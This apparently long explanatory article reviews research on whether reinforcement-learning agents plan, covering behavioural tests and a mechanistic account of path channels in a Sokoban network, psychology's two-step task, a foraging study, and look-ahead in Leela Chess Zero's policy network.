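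The agent that crosses town by memorised routes doesn't plan them, but if its memory covered every starting point and destination, an observer who asked it for enough routes could reconstruct the street map, because the routes depend on the layout of the streets. The extraction methods do a good deal of calculation to recover the map, so recovering it reveals little about how the agent arrives at a route.

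Success also does not show that an agent has an accurate model, even when its designers built it to learn one. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents with an explicit learned model on three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Two of the designs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though, within a few steps, their models' predictions drifted away from what actually happened. The researchers suggest that the training objectives allowed task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks held predictive information that compensated for the poor model.

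An agent that plans on a map and an agent with memorised routes differ in how they adapt to a change. When a street closes, one correction to the map alters every route that used the street, whereas memorised routes need correcting one by one. The equivalent test for a network is to find where it stores the effect of an action, alter it there, and see whether all the choices that depend on it change accordingly. This requires access to the mechanism, which researchers have for the transition model they found in the Sokoban agent's weights.

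## Tests of behaviour with thinking time, pacing and unfamiliar levels

Researchers tested whether the Sokoban network behaved like a planner before anyone had looked inside it. Guez and colleagues began these tests by looking for the three effects by which they defined planning: generalisation, data efficiency and a benefit from extra time. They expected a planner to generalise because it can work out a new position without remembering a similar one, and to need less data because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the right move in every position.

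### How the network compared with others

Guez's team trained the DRC and six other designs on the same Sokoban levels. Three of the six had planning built into their structure. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent, runs a learned model forward and feeds the predictions to its policy. ATreeC builds a small search tree inside the network, and a value iteration network repeats the sweeps described earlier. The table shows the share of unseen ordinary levels that each design solved.

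| Network | Structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model, imagined futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built-in search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Built-in value iteration | 12% | 56% |

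The DRC beat all three designs with built-in planning, so a network evidently does not need a planning structure from its designers to play Sokoban well. But the plain CNN also beat those three, even though it chooses each move from a single picture and has no memory. It solved 92% of unfamiliar levels, so most ordinary levels do not require the agent to carry a plan from one move to the next. The LSTM, which had a memory but no grid, solved only 74%. The ranking therefore seems to reflect how well each network's design suits a grid at least as much as it reflects planning.

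Fit also affected how fast the networks learned. On a simpler task, finding a way through a 32-by-32 grid of obstacles, the value iteration network solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, solving 99% to the value iteration network's 97%.

On harder Sokoban levels, the best DRC agents solved 95% of the medium test set and 80% of the hard set. The agent that solved 80% was a variant with nine layers and no repetition, trained on medium levels. It played through the hard set in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the same levels but took ten hours, so an explicit search could still find solutions that the larger network missed.

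To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000 and compared DRC(3,3) with the smaller DRC(1,1). The larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on the test set than on its training set, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. They also tested networks trained on levels with four boxes on levels with seven. Performance fell by 3.5% for the larger network and 18.5% for the smaller one. I2A had lost 34% in the same test.

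These results fit planning, since a planner can apply the same procedure to a fifth box, but they also fit a set of local rules. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every square, so a rule it has learned for one box carries over to the next. Guez's team also trained the two networks to imitate an expert instead of learning from reward. The larger one again generalised better, although both made similar numbers of errors in training. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from the architecture, whether or not the network has learned to plan.

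### Extra time before the first move

The third test seems closer to planning. Guez and colleagues made trained networks do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which let them compute while the board stayed the same. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simple LSTM did not improve, so not every recurrent network benefits from extra steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues replicated the result. Their agent has no action for standing still, so they fed it the first picture repeatedly and discarded the moves it chose. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate on medium validation levels by 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to about 81.3%. The agent solved a further 6.9% of the levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without the extra time.

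In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report the same 4.7% gain for a network that sees the first picture ten times, and credit it to the 2019 paper. In that paper, Guez's team tested up to ten steps but gave the gain only as "about 5%". The 2025 paper probably combines Guez's set-up with the 4.7% from another study. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the success rate starts to drop only beyond 16 steps, and then only slightly.

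The extra time mostly prevents greedy mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. In one example, it nudged a box sideways, started pushing a second box and blocked the only way through for a third. With six thinking steps, it delivered the second box first and left room for the others. On another level, though, extra time led the agent to a longer solution with needless backtracking.

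Taufeeque's team measured the benefit of thinking time as the difference in success between eight thinking steps and none. Most of this benefit emerged in the first 70 million steps of a 2-billion-step training run. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, and so became less short-sighted by default. Another possible explanation is that fewer failures remained for extra time to fix, since the agent solved 48% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 77% at the end.

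Six thinking steps give the network 54 more layers of sequential computation. The plan that probes decode becomes longer and more accurate over these steps, so the network is using them productively. This rules out a one-step lookup, but the network could still be applying a long chain of heuristics.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs more thinking time on levels that are hard for a conventional search. For each level, they compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed with the number of nodes, or partial solutions, that A* expanded before finding the best solution. They found no clear relation. This is evidence against a search that resembles A*, which examines one partial solution at a time and slows down when a level has many plausible wrong turns. But a network that updates every square at once could follow many routes in parallel, and its thinking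 time would then depend on how long the routes are. Consistent with this, the levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions. The comparison with A* is therefore little evidence for or against planning that runs in parallel.

### Pacing

The experimenter adds thinking steps, but the agent also seems to get extra time for itself. It sometimes walks in a cycle back to the same square without touching a box. Each cycle reduces its reward and leaves the board unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and counted 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels. Most began in the first five moves, before the agent had done anything irreversible.

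They suspected that the agent paces in order to compute. To test this, they first gave it six thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. Then they let the agent play normally until it was about to begin a cycle, and made it take the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it had originally made after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median length of a whole solution in training. The pacing evidently helped mainly by giving the agent time to compute.

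The team also retrained the network with an action for standing still. The penalty for moving was 0.1, as before, while the penalty for standing still varied between 0.05 and 0.1. The agent stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was smaller, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed. Standing still therefore replaced cycles, which would not be expected if the cycles were mere clumsiness. The retrained networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

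If an agent paced for six moves on every level, the extra moves would lower its return on a typical level by about 1.2, while solving 4.6% more levels would raise it by only about 0.2. Pacing can increase the return only on levels where the agent would otherwise be likely to make an early push that leaves the level unsolvable, and the decoded plans do tend to be worse at the start of a pacing cycle than at the same point in levels without one.

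Some cycles have other causes. Taufeeque's team built a level with one box and two equally good routes to it. The agent took three steps right, came back, and went left. The agent also circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, presumably because no move can help.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe most of the pacing as deliberate, which may suggest more than they found. They trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in the middle of a cycle. It scored an F1 of 31%, against 13% for always answering yes, and they concluded that the network probably does not represent being in a cycle. A simple learned rule, such as pushing nothing until the signal for some route is strong, would be enough to produce pacing. An agent with this rule would wander while the signal builds up, without needing to represent that it is waiting. Pacing is good evidence that training rewarded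 the use of extra computation, but it does not show what the network computes.

### Larger boards and unusual levels

If the network has learned a general procedure, that procedure should work on boards of other sizes. The DRC's convolutional layers can process a grid of any size, but the output layer that chooses the action accepts only ten by ten squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layer with linear probes trained to predict the agent's next action from the activations at each square. They combined the predictions from all squares into one choice, using weights fitted on 3,000 levels. On medium levels of the normal size, this replacement chose the same action as the original output layer 78% of the time.

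The adapted network was tested on a public collection of levels designed by people. It solved 64 of the 484 levels larger than ten squares in both directions, 38 of the 203 larger in one direction, and 221 of the 486 that fitted the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. In most sets, two to four thinking steps helped and further steps did not, but the network solved one level only after 128 steps.

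That is impressive transfer for a network with no further training, though it failed most of the levels. Many of these are difficult for people too. It also often failed levels of the normal size, so board size was not the only obstacle. The substitute output layer picks a different move from the original about one time in five, so it may have caused failures on some levels that the rest of the network could handle.

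The network failed in a more revealing way on levels that are long but easy. The researchers built square levels in which the network has to push boxes from the left side through a series of zig-zag lanes to targets on the right. It solved every level up to 15 by 15, which has five lanes, but failed every level from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the levels it failed, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the complete path.

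A textbook search would find a longer route if given more time, but the network's procedure appears to have a maximum range, possibly because the signal marking a route fades or becomes unstable over long distances. In line with this, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by scaling up the weights that extend routes. On that reading, the network can extend a route step by step, but training tuned its procedure for small boards. The limited range therefore shows that the procedure isn't a general search, but it doesn't show that the network merely matches patterns.

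The agent also fails on an ordinary board from one training level, where it puts a box on a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely while another target stays empty. Taufeeque's team compare this to Sussman's anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in 1973. It affects programs that pursue subgoals one at a time and undo one while achieving another. Those programs were planners, so the mistake is compatible with planning, though of a rather crude kind. The team report that such cases are rare.

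### The two-step task and what choices can reveal

Psychologists have spent years on the same problem in people and animals. They also distinguish model-based from model-free behaviour, but they use the terms to describe how a subject chooses. A model-based subject predicts where each action leads, while a model-free one relies on how much reward each action has brought before. The best-known test, the two-step task, was meant to tell the two apart from choices alone.

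A simplified version works as follows. The subject chooses action A or B. A leads to room a 80% of the time and to room b otherwise, and B does the reverse. One room pays a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and now and then the rooms swap. The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in room b by chance, and receives a reward. A model-free subject repeats A, because A has just paid. A model-based subject reasons that room b is good and that B is the usual way there. If it valued both rooms at 0.5 and now values b at 0.6, it computes

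Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52

Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58

and switches to B. Experimenters therefore look at how often subjects repeat their choice. If a reward makes them stay after a common transition but switch after a rare one, the usual conclusion is that they used a model.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents whose workings they knew and found that this conclusion can be wrong. Even their simplest model-free agent, which ignores transitions, showed the model-based pattern in the simplified task. When the agent strongly prefers an action, that action is usually the right one, and the right action produces more rewarded common transitions. The agent therefore tends to repeat its choice after such transitions because it already preferred that action. A corrected analysis, which takes account of whether each choice was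 right, removed this effect.

Two other agents were harder to distinguish from model-based ones. The first, "reward-as-cue", treats the previous trial's outcome as a signal. It learns by model-free methods to choose A after a reward in room a or no reward in room b, and B in the other two cases. The agent follows these four fixed habits without predicting anything, yet its choices look model-based on the corrected test. Only an analysis of earlier trials reveals the difference, because events from two or more trials ago don't influence its choices.

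The second agent updates its estimate of which room is currently the good one after every trial. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if a is probably the good room and B if b is, without working out where an action would lead. Its choices looked very similar to those of the model-based agent in all these analyses, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a mathematical model of each agent to the choices and checking which fitted better. That method works when the true strategy is on the list of candidates, but nobody has such a list for a trained network.

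Planning also barely increases reward in the original version of the task, where the common transition happens only 70% of the time and the reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75. With the best settings for each, the model-based agent won 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free agent won 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found no gain from planning in its simulations. In the simplified version, the model-based agent won 64.9% and the model-free agent 59.4%. A subject trained on that version therefore has a reason to plan, but an equally good reason to learn the strategy that imitates planning.

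In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) reported model-based behaviour from a recurrent network trained by model-free methods. Training adjusted the network's weights over many related tasks. This produced a second learning procedure that runs entirely in the network's activity, so the trained network can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. On the two-step task, its choices followed the model-based pattern. It may have learned to use a model of the transitions. But tracking which room is currently good and choosing by a fixed rule would produce much the same choices, and a network could well learn to do that from training on many trials of the task.

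Experimenters can make planning harder to imitate by changing the task's rules. In the task used in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the transitions reverse from time to time, so that A starts to lead mostly to b. A fixed habit such as "after a reward in a, choose A" then stops working, while a subject with a model can correct it. But an agent could in principle learn to track both the transitions and the good room, and keep a separate rule for each of the four combinations. It could handle every further change by adding more rules, but the set of rules would grow quickly and become less plausible as an explanation.

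In the behavioural tests in Sokoban, Guez's and Taufeeque's teams changed the layouts, the number of boxes and the size of the board, but never the effect of a push. A Sokoban agent that recognises corridors that must stay open, and has a rule for them, is the counterpart of the agent that tracks the good room.

### Foraging in a large world

Outside puzzles, behaviour can look even more like planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent neural network agents trained with PPO in ForageWorld, a survival game on a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and is rewarded for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Its food is cows that wander from fixed places and run out, so it has to leave a patch and come back later.

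In a new arena, the trained agents first explored in widening loops, then walked directly back to patches they had found, much as foraging animals do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed which patch an agent would choose, looking at the point 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches that they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Networks without memory did much worse.

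Choosing a distant patch and walking there involves memory, and the researchers call the behaviour planning-like. But in their analysis they describe the choice as a weighted sum of each patch's features. An agent that computed such a sum and headed for the highest-scoring patch would be using a heuristic, even though the walk takes 50 steps and looks purposeful.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained decoders on the network's activity and could predict the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps ahead with better than chance accuracy. They take this as support for long-range planning, but regular habits would also make the agent's future position easy to decode, as long as the network's activity encodes its current position. Besides learning from reward, the network had been trained to report that position. When the researchers removed this additional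 objective, the decoders fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. Training on reward alone had not produced a position code that the decoders could read, so the decoding result is weak evidence that model-free training by itself produces plans.

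## How the Sokoban agent builds a plan, from its weights

Probes and edits can show that an agent stores a plan and acts on it, but an agent that had memorised its routes would pass the same tests. Researchers therefore need to know how the Sokoban network finds a route. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of this for the DRC(3,3) network their group had trained the year before. They worked out the procedure from the network's weights, which stay the same on every level, and checked it by altering activations and weights. Their partial explanation covers how the network finds a route for one box much better than how it decides which box to move and when.

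### Path channels

The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each of the 96 channels holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque's team inspected all of them by hand and found that many, which they call path channels, mark future moves. When a "box-right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box right from that square. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a box-down channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a box-right channel at the next two. Some path channels use negative numbers where others use positive ones, and in many the activity is a square or two away from the part of the board it represents.

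| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Next action, on every square | 4 | The same move, copied across the board |
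| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unexplained |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To check the labels, the team used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from features of the present board and the agent's later moves. The correlation averaged 66% for box-movement channels and 51% for agent-movement channels. The correlation stayed below 20% when the team used the present board alone, so these channels hold information that the network has computed. The unlabelled channels reached 40%, and some of them may also hold some information about the plan.

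Short-term path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term ones predict moves until the end of the level. The network needs both because two boxes may leave the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The short-term channels then hold "right" while a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it keeps a gate of the short-term box-down channel closed. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the gate opens and the stored "down" enters that channel.

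In a first causal test, the researchers erased what a set of channels held from the previous step, so the network had to recompute those channels from the current picture and the rest of its state. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

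The network's memory of its plan is therefore mostly in the path channels. The comparison is slightly biased in their favour, because eight of the other channels hold only the next action, which the network recomputes at every step and so doesn't need to remember. The network still solved some levels without this memory, presumably those simple enough for it to replan before each move.

In the second test, the team tried to change the agent's next action on 10,000 moves by editing a group's activations according to its label. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box-movement channels and 53.2% for agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The two groups of next-action channels scored 98.9% and 99.7%, which confirms their labels but is little evidence of planning, because these channels come just before the output. In the group's 2024 study, edits based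 on linear probes had scored 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement, so reading the channels directly is a large improvement for the agent's moves and at most a small one for the boxes.

### How a route grows

The procedure starts from the picture of the board. The encoder's two layers contain no nonlinear step, so the researchers could multiply them and the weights that follow into single filters of nine by nine squares. These filters detect a box, a target or the agent a few squares away. In a box-right channel, they activate a few squares to the right of a box, where it would go if pushed right, and a few squares to the left of a target, which a box moving right would cross to reach it. The network thus begins with a short segment at each end of a possible route.

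Other filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these segments. Let R(x, y) be the strength of the mark "push a box right from column x, row y", and let D(x, y) be the same for pushing down, with rows counted from the top. Leaving out the gates, and the terms for the other directions, one update of R is roughly

R_new(x, y) = a R(x − 1, y) + b R(x + 1, y) + t D(x, y − 1) − k D(x, y) − n(x, y)

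The first term extends a route forwards. A box pushed right from column x − 1 arrives in column x, from which the agent can push it right again. The second term extends a route backwards from a target. If the route continues right from column x + 1, the box could have come from column x. The third adds a turn, because a box pushed down from the row above arrives on this square. The term with k makes the two directions inhibit each other, and n is large at obstacles and at the ends of a route. The weights a and b are larger than t, so routes run straight until something blocks them. The real network spreads this computation over many kernels, most of which differ from the ideal pattern by a shift or an extra square or two.

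A plan forms in fewer updates when it grows from both the box and the target. If the box is eight pushes from the target in a straight line and each segment grows by one square per update, a plan that grows only from the box takes eight updates, while segments growing from both ends meet after four. Bush and colleagues had already seen plans grow from both ends when they decoded them with probes, and the reason can be found in the weights.

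The shift from column x − 1 to column x represents what a push does, and Taufeeque's team describe it as part of a learned transition model. *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, by Dittadi, Bolander and Winther, follows the usual definition of a transition function, which takes a whole state and an action and returns the whole next state. In Sokoban, that would have to include where the agent ends up, whether it can get behind the box to push it, and which routes the moved box now blocks. The extension kernels contain only the change of position. A standard search algorithm can use the model that Dittadi and colleagues learned, but it could not use these kernels alone.

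A route would continue through walls and past its target if nothing stopped it. On a finished box-right route, the researchers found that the extension kernels spill over into the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets contribute negative values at those squares, which cancel the spillover. Similar negative values stop routes at walls. So the network represents which moves are impossible separately from the effect of a move.

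### How the network abandons a dead end

Extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones. The output gate in this network ranges from −1 to 1, rather than the standard 0 to 1, so it can give a square next to a wall a strongly negative value. The kernels then pass that value along the route, which weakens the route square by square.

Taufeeque's team observed this on a specially built 20-by-20 level. The segment growing backwards from the target reached a fork, where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the straight kernels have larger weights, then later turned and hit a wall. By step 5, the negative value at the wall was spreading back towards the fork. As the marks there weakened, the other branch began to grow, and by step 9 it had joined the segment coming from the box. The detour took about twelve ticks.

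When the researchers forced the values beside the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They then repeated the test on 512 ordinary levels, at moments when a mark had lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as inhibiting rival directions and avoiding pushes that would leave a box stuck. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the test without such cases. The test also measures how often a negative neighbour caused a loss, not how often the network escapes from dead ends.

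A textbook backtracking program records the fork and the branches it has tried. The researchers describe no such record in this network. The second branch grows because the first no longer suppresses it, and the wall, which is still in the input image, presumably keeps the first branch from growing back.

### How one route wins

To see how the network chooses between routes, the team built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The kernels extend both routes. The routes conflict at the box's square, where the box-down and box-right channels are both active. The kernels that connect the short-term channels of different directions have negative weights, so each direction weakens the other there. The down-first route started slightly stronger, and over the six ticks of steps 1 and 2 it became dominant and the right-first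 route switched off.

A small calculation shows why a slight lead is enough. Suppose that at each tick a direction's new strength is 1.5 times its old strength minus 0.5 times its rival's, kept between 0 and 1. These numbers are invented, not taken from the network's weights.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down first | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Right first | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |

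The difference between the two directions doubles at every tick, so a lead of 0.04 is enough for one to win within five ticks. If we delete the inhibition and keep the factor of 1.5, both directions rise to 1 and stay there. The real network behaved the same way. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes remained active and the network could no longer settle on one.

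The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can use them to store a different move for the same square and use it later, for example when two boxes' paths cross.

### From a route to a move

Before the agent can push a box along its planned route, it has to walk to the correct side of the box. The agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. They also have their own extension kernels, which draw a path from the agent to the box.

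At the second tick of each step, the next-action channels pick out the mark on the agent's own square. At the third tick, pooling copies the strongest value to every square of the board, and the output layer reads the action from there. Pooling loses the signal's position, but the output layer needs only the direction. After the agent moves, the new picture shows it on a different square, and the encoder responds there with the opposite sign to the plan. This deletes the move just made, so the plan shortens from the front as the agent carries it out.

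The network seems to carry most of its plan from one step to the next in the layers' outputs (h in the equations given earlier), even though an LSTM's cell state is designed for long-term storage. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, performance fell by only 21%. When they did the same to the outputs, the network solved no levels, although a failure that complete may partly reflect general damage to the network.

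### Why shorter routes usually win

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent uses the strength of a route's marks to evaluate its plans, much as it would use a value function. Targets add positive values to the marks and obstacles add negative ones. The extension kernels spread both along the route, and the agent chooses the route with the strongest marks. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

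The path channels differ from a true value function in how they treat length. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so taking a route four squares longer lowers the total reward by at least 0.4 before discounting, and a true value function would give that route a lower value. According to the researchers, the path channels don't represent length at all. The agent favors shorter routes because they connect sooner. If two routes of six and ten squares each grow by one square per update from both ends, the shorter one connects after three updates and the longer one after five. Once the shorter route connects, it becomes stronger, and inhibition begins to remove the longer one before it can connect.

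The team tested that explanation on a level with a short route and a long one. They set the network's starting state so that both routes were already planned except for the last two squares, so the short route would no longer be finished first. The network extended both and chose the longer one, because its straight run into the target gave it higher activation there. A planner that compared the total lengths of the two routes would have chosen the short one from any starting state.

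This test used a single level with an artificial starting state, and the claim that length plays no part may be too strong. On very large boards, the original network's marks fade after 10 to 15 squares, so a long route can be weaker because of its length. But the fading does not follow the step penalty, and the longer route still won in the test. The researchers think the network's separate value output, the critic, probably estimates the remaining step penalties by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes something that depends on length, but only after it has drawn the route, and it doesn't use that estimate to choose between routes.

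In ordinary levels, the head start makes arrival time a good substitute for length. Breadth-first search, a standard planning algorithm, makes the same substitution. It explores outwards from the start one step at a time and stops at the first route to reach the goal, without adding up any lengths. This guarantees a shortest route when every step has the same length. The Sokoban network has no such guarantee, because its straight segments grow more strongly than those with turns.

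### Larger boards and other training runs

If extension kernels build the routes, strengthening them should let the network plan further. The team tested this on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, where the original network's route faded before it could connect. After they scaled up the weights, the marks travelled further without fading and the agent solved the level. A smaller change let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before.

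The paper's main text and appendix describe this experiment differently. The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the extension kernels. The appendix gives 1.2, applied to all kernels that read the hidden state, and shows the network getting stuck with a factor of 1.4. If the appendix is right, the change also strengthened inhibition and pruning, so it was less specific than the main text suggests.

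An example with an invented figure shows why the factor might matter so much. If each extension kept 85% of a mark's strength, about 9% would be left after 15 squares. A factor of 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102% per square, which roughly preserves the signal. A factor of 1.4 would raise it to 119%, and marks would grow until they reached their limit everywhere, leaving little difference between good routes and bad ones. This pattern fits the two results in the appendix.

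The agent's success on the 40-by-40 level is strong evidence that it isn't recalling memorised solutions. Training never included a board of that size, and the researchers changed the strength of the weights without adding any information about the level. The result also fits Guez and colleagues' expectation that a planner would generalise.

Most of the analysis concerns one trained network, but the team also examined four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent movement in the new networks, compared with 38 in the original. These counts are rough, since labelling by hand had given 30 for the original. All four networks had extension kernels that work forwards and backwards, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. Training this architecture therefore seems to produce this solution reliably.

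### What kind of algorithm this is

Taufeeque's team list four parts that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing among the results. They find a counterpart to each in the network, but these differ from the originals in ways that affect how the network should be classified. The table compares the route-building mechanism with tree search, with value iteration, and with the fixed reactions to patterns expected under the heuristic hypothesis.

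| | Tree search | Value iteration | Fixed reactions to patterns | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores about the future | Possible states of the whole board | One value for each state | Nothing | Future moves, with a strength at each square |
| Use of an action's effect | Computes the next state in each branch | Updates all states in every sweep | None | Moves marks to the next square, all over the board |
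| Alternatives | Many, in separate branches | All, merged by taking the best | None worked out | A few partial routes, until one suppresses the rest |
| Response to an obstacle ahead | Lowers the branch's value | Lowers the values of earlier states | Depends on a rule for that pattern | Weakens the route back to the fork |
| Cost of a longer route | Counted | Counted | Not counted | Not counted, but longer routes finish later |

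The network is closer to value iteration than to tree search. Like value iteration, it updates every square at once with the same local rule, and each update carries information a short distance. But value iteration for the whole puzzle would need a value for every arrangement of boxes and player, up to about 38 million for each layout of walls, while the network's hidden state has only 9,600 numbers (96 for each of 100 squares). So the mechanism resembles value iteration over the squares that one box could occupy, done for several boxes together.

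Each mark stands for a future move, and the network places the next mark where that move would take the box. If a route fails several squares ahead, that failure makes the agent choose the surviving route at the fork. This meets the definition of planning used by Bush and colleagues. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives a checklist for emergent planning that includes gradual refinement, revision of routes that fail, growth from both ends and several partial plans at once. The network has all four, but this adds little independent support because the list closely follows what researchers had already found in this kind of network.

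The case for calling it a set of parallel heuristics starts with the kernels, which each apply a fixed local rule, such as "if a route goes right from here, mark the next square too". No part of the explained mechanism compares two complete routes. The preference for straight lines is built into the weights, and a tiny difference in strength can decide the outcome. Taufeeque's team also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason, which would not happen if the agent compared routes by their merits.

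Planning algorithms can consist of local rules, so finding such rules in the Sokoban network doesn't settle whether it plans. The blog post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network from the same line of research, trained on nine-by-nine mazes with the correct paths as answers. Its output on one larger maze suggests that the network marks dead ends as negative, marks the start and the goal as positive, and spreads both through the corridors. At a junction, the spreading pauses until all but one of the branches have filled, which eventually leaves only the path. This known method, called dead-end filling, works because those mazes have only one path between any two squares, so the network never has to compare routes. Sokoban boards have several routes, so the Sokoban network needs a way to choose between them, and inhibition between directions provides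 one.

Whether the network plans should depend on whether it uses the effects of actions to work out where a course of action leads, and whether the result can change its present choice. The route-building mechanism does both. The best evidence comes from the experiment that forced values beside the wall. When the researchers changed what the network registered as blocked, it drew a different route. This refutes the heuristic hypothesis for this part of the network. It seems fair to describe the network as a parallel route planner with a crude way of choosing.

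It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not, using a definition that requires several plans and an evaluation of each. The later work found several partial plans and a mechanism that ranks them by whether a route connects and how strongly, but not by how much reward it would bring. This counts as search only if "evaluation" is read broadly enough to include such a ranking. The researchers read it that way and present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, though the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version uses the more careful phrase "planning-like algorithm".

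The larger uncertainty is how the network handles interactions between boxes. If it planned each box's route using only the current board, it would often block a corridor that another box still needed. Taufeeque's team say their account does not explain how or when the network switches between boxes, which it sometimes does halfway through a route to save steps. Yet the extra thinking time described earlier helped mainly by correcting the order in which the agent placed the boxes. The network might be planning here, by predicting how moving one box would affect another's route, or it might be using heuristics, such as learned rules for recognising dangerous arrangements.

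## Look-ahead in a chess network that answers in one pass

Unlike the Sokoban network, a feed-forward network has to complete any planning in one pass through its layers. Researchers have looked for this kind of planning in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine in which a neural network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. They switch off the search and study only the policy network, which takes a position as input and assigns each legal move a probability. The network plays well without search. A bot using a slightly smaller version earned ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well above those of most amateurs.

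### A network trained to match a search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates in turn. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

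An attention head can connect any two squares in a single layer, so distance on the board matters less than in the Sokoban network. But each layer runs only once per move, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can compute in sequence.

Leela isn't a purely model-free agent. Its developers generated training games by self-play, in which a tree search using the exact rules of chess chose every move. They then trained the policy network to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move, by minimising

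loss = − Σ s(a) log π(a), summed over the legal moves a

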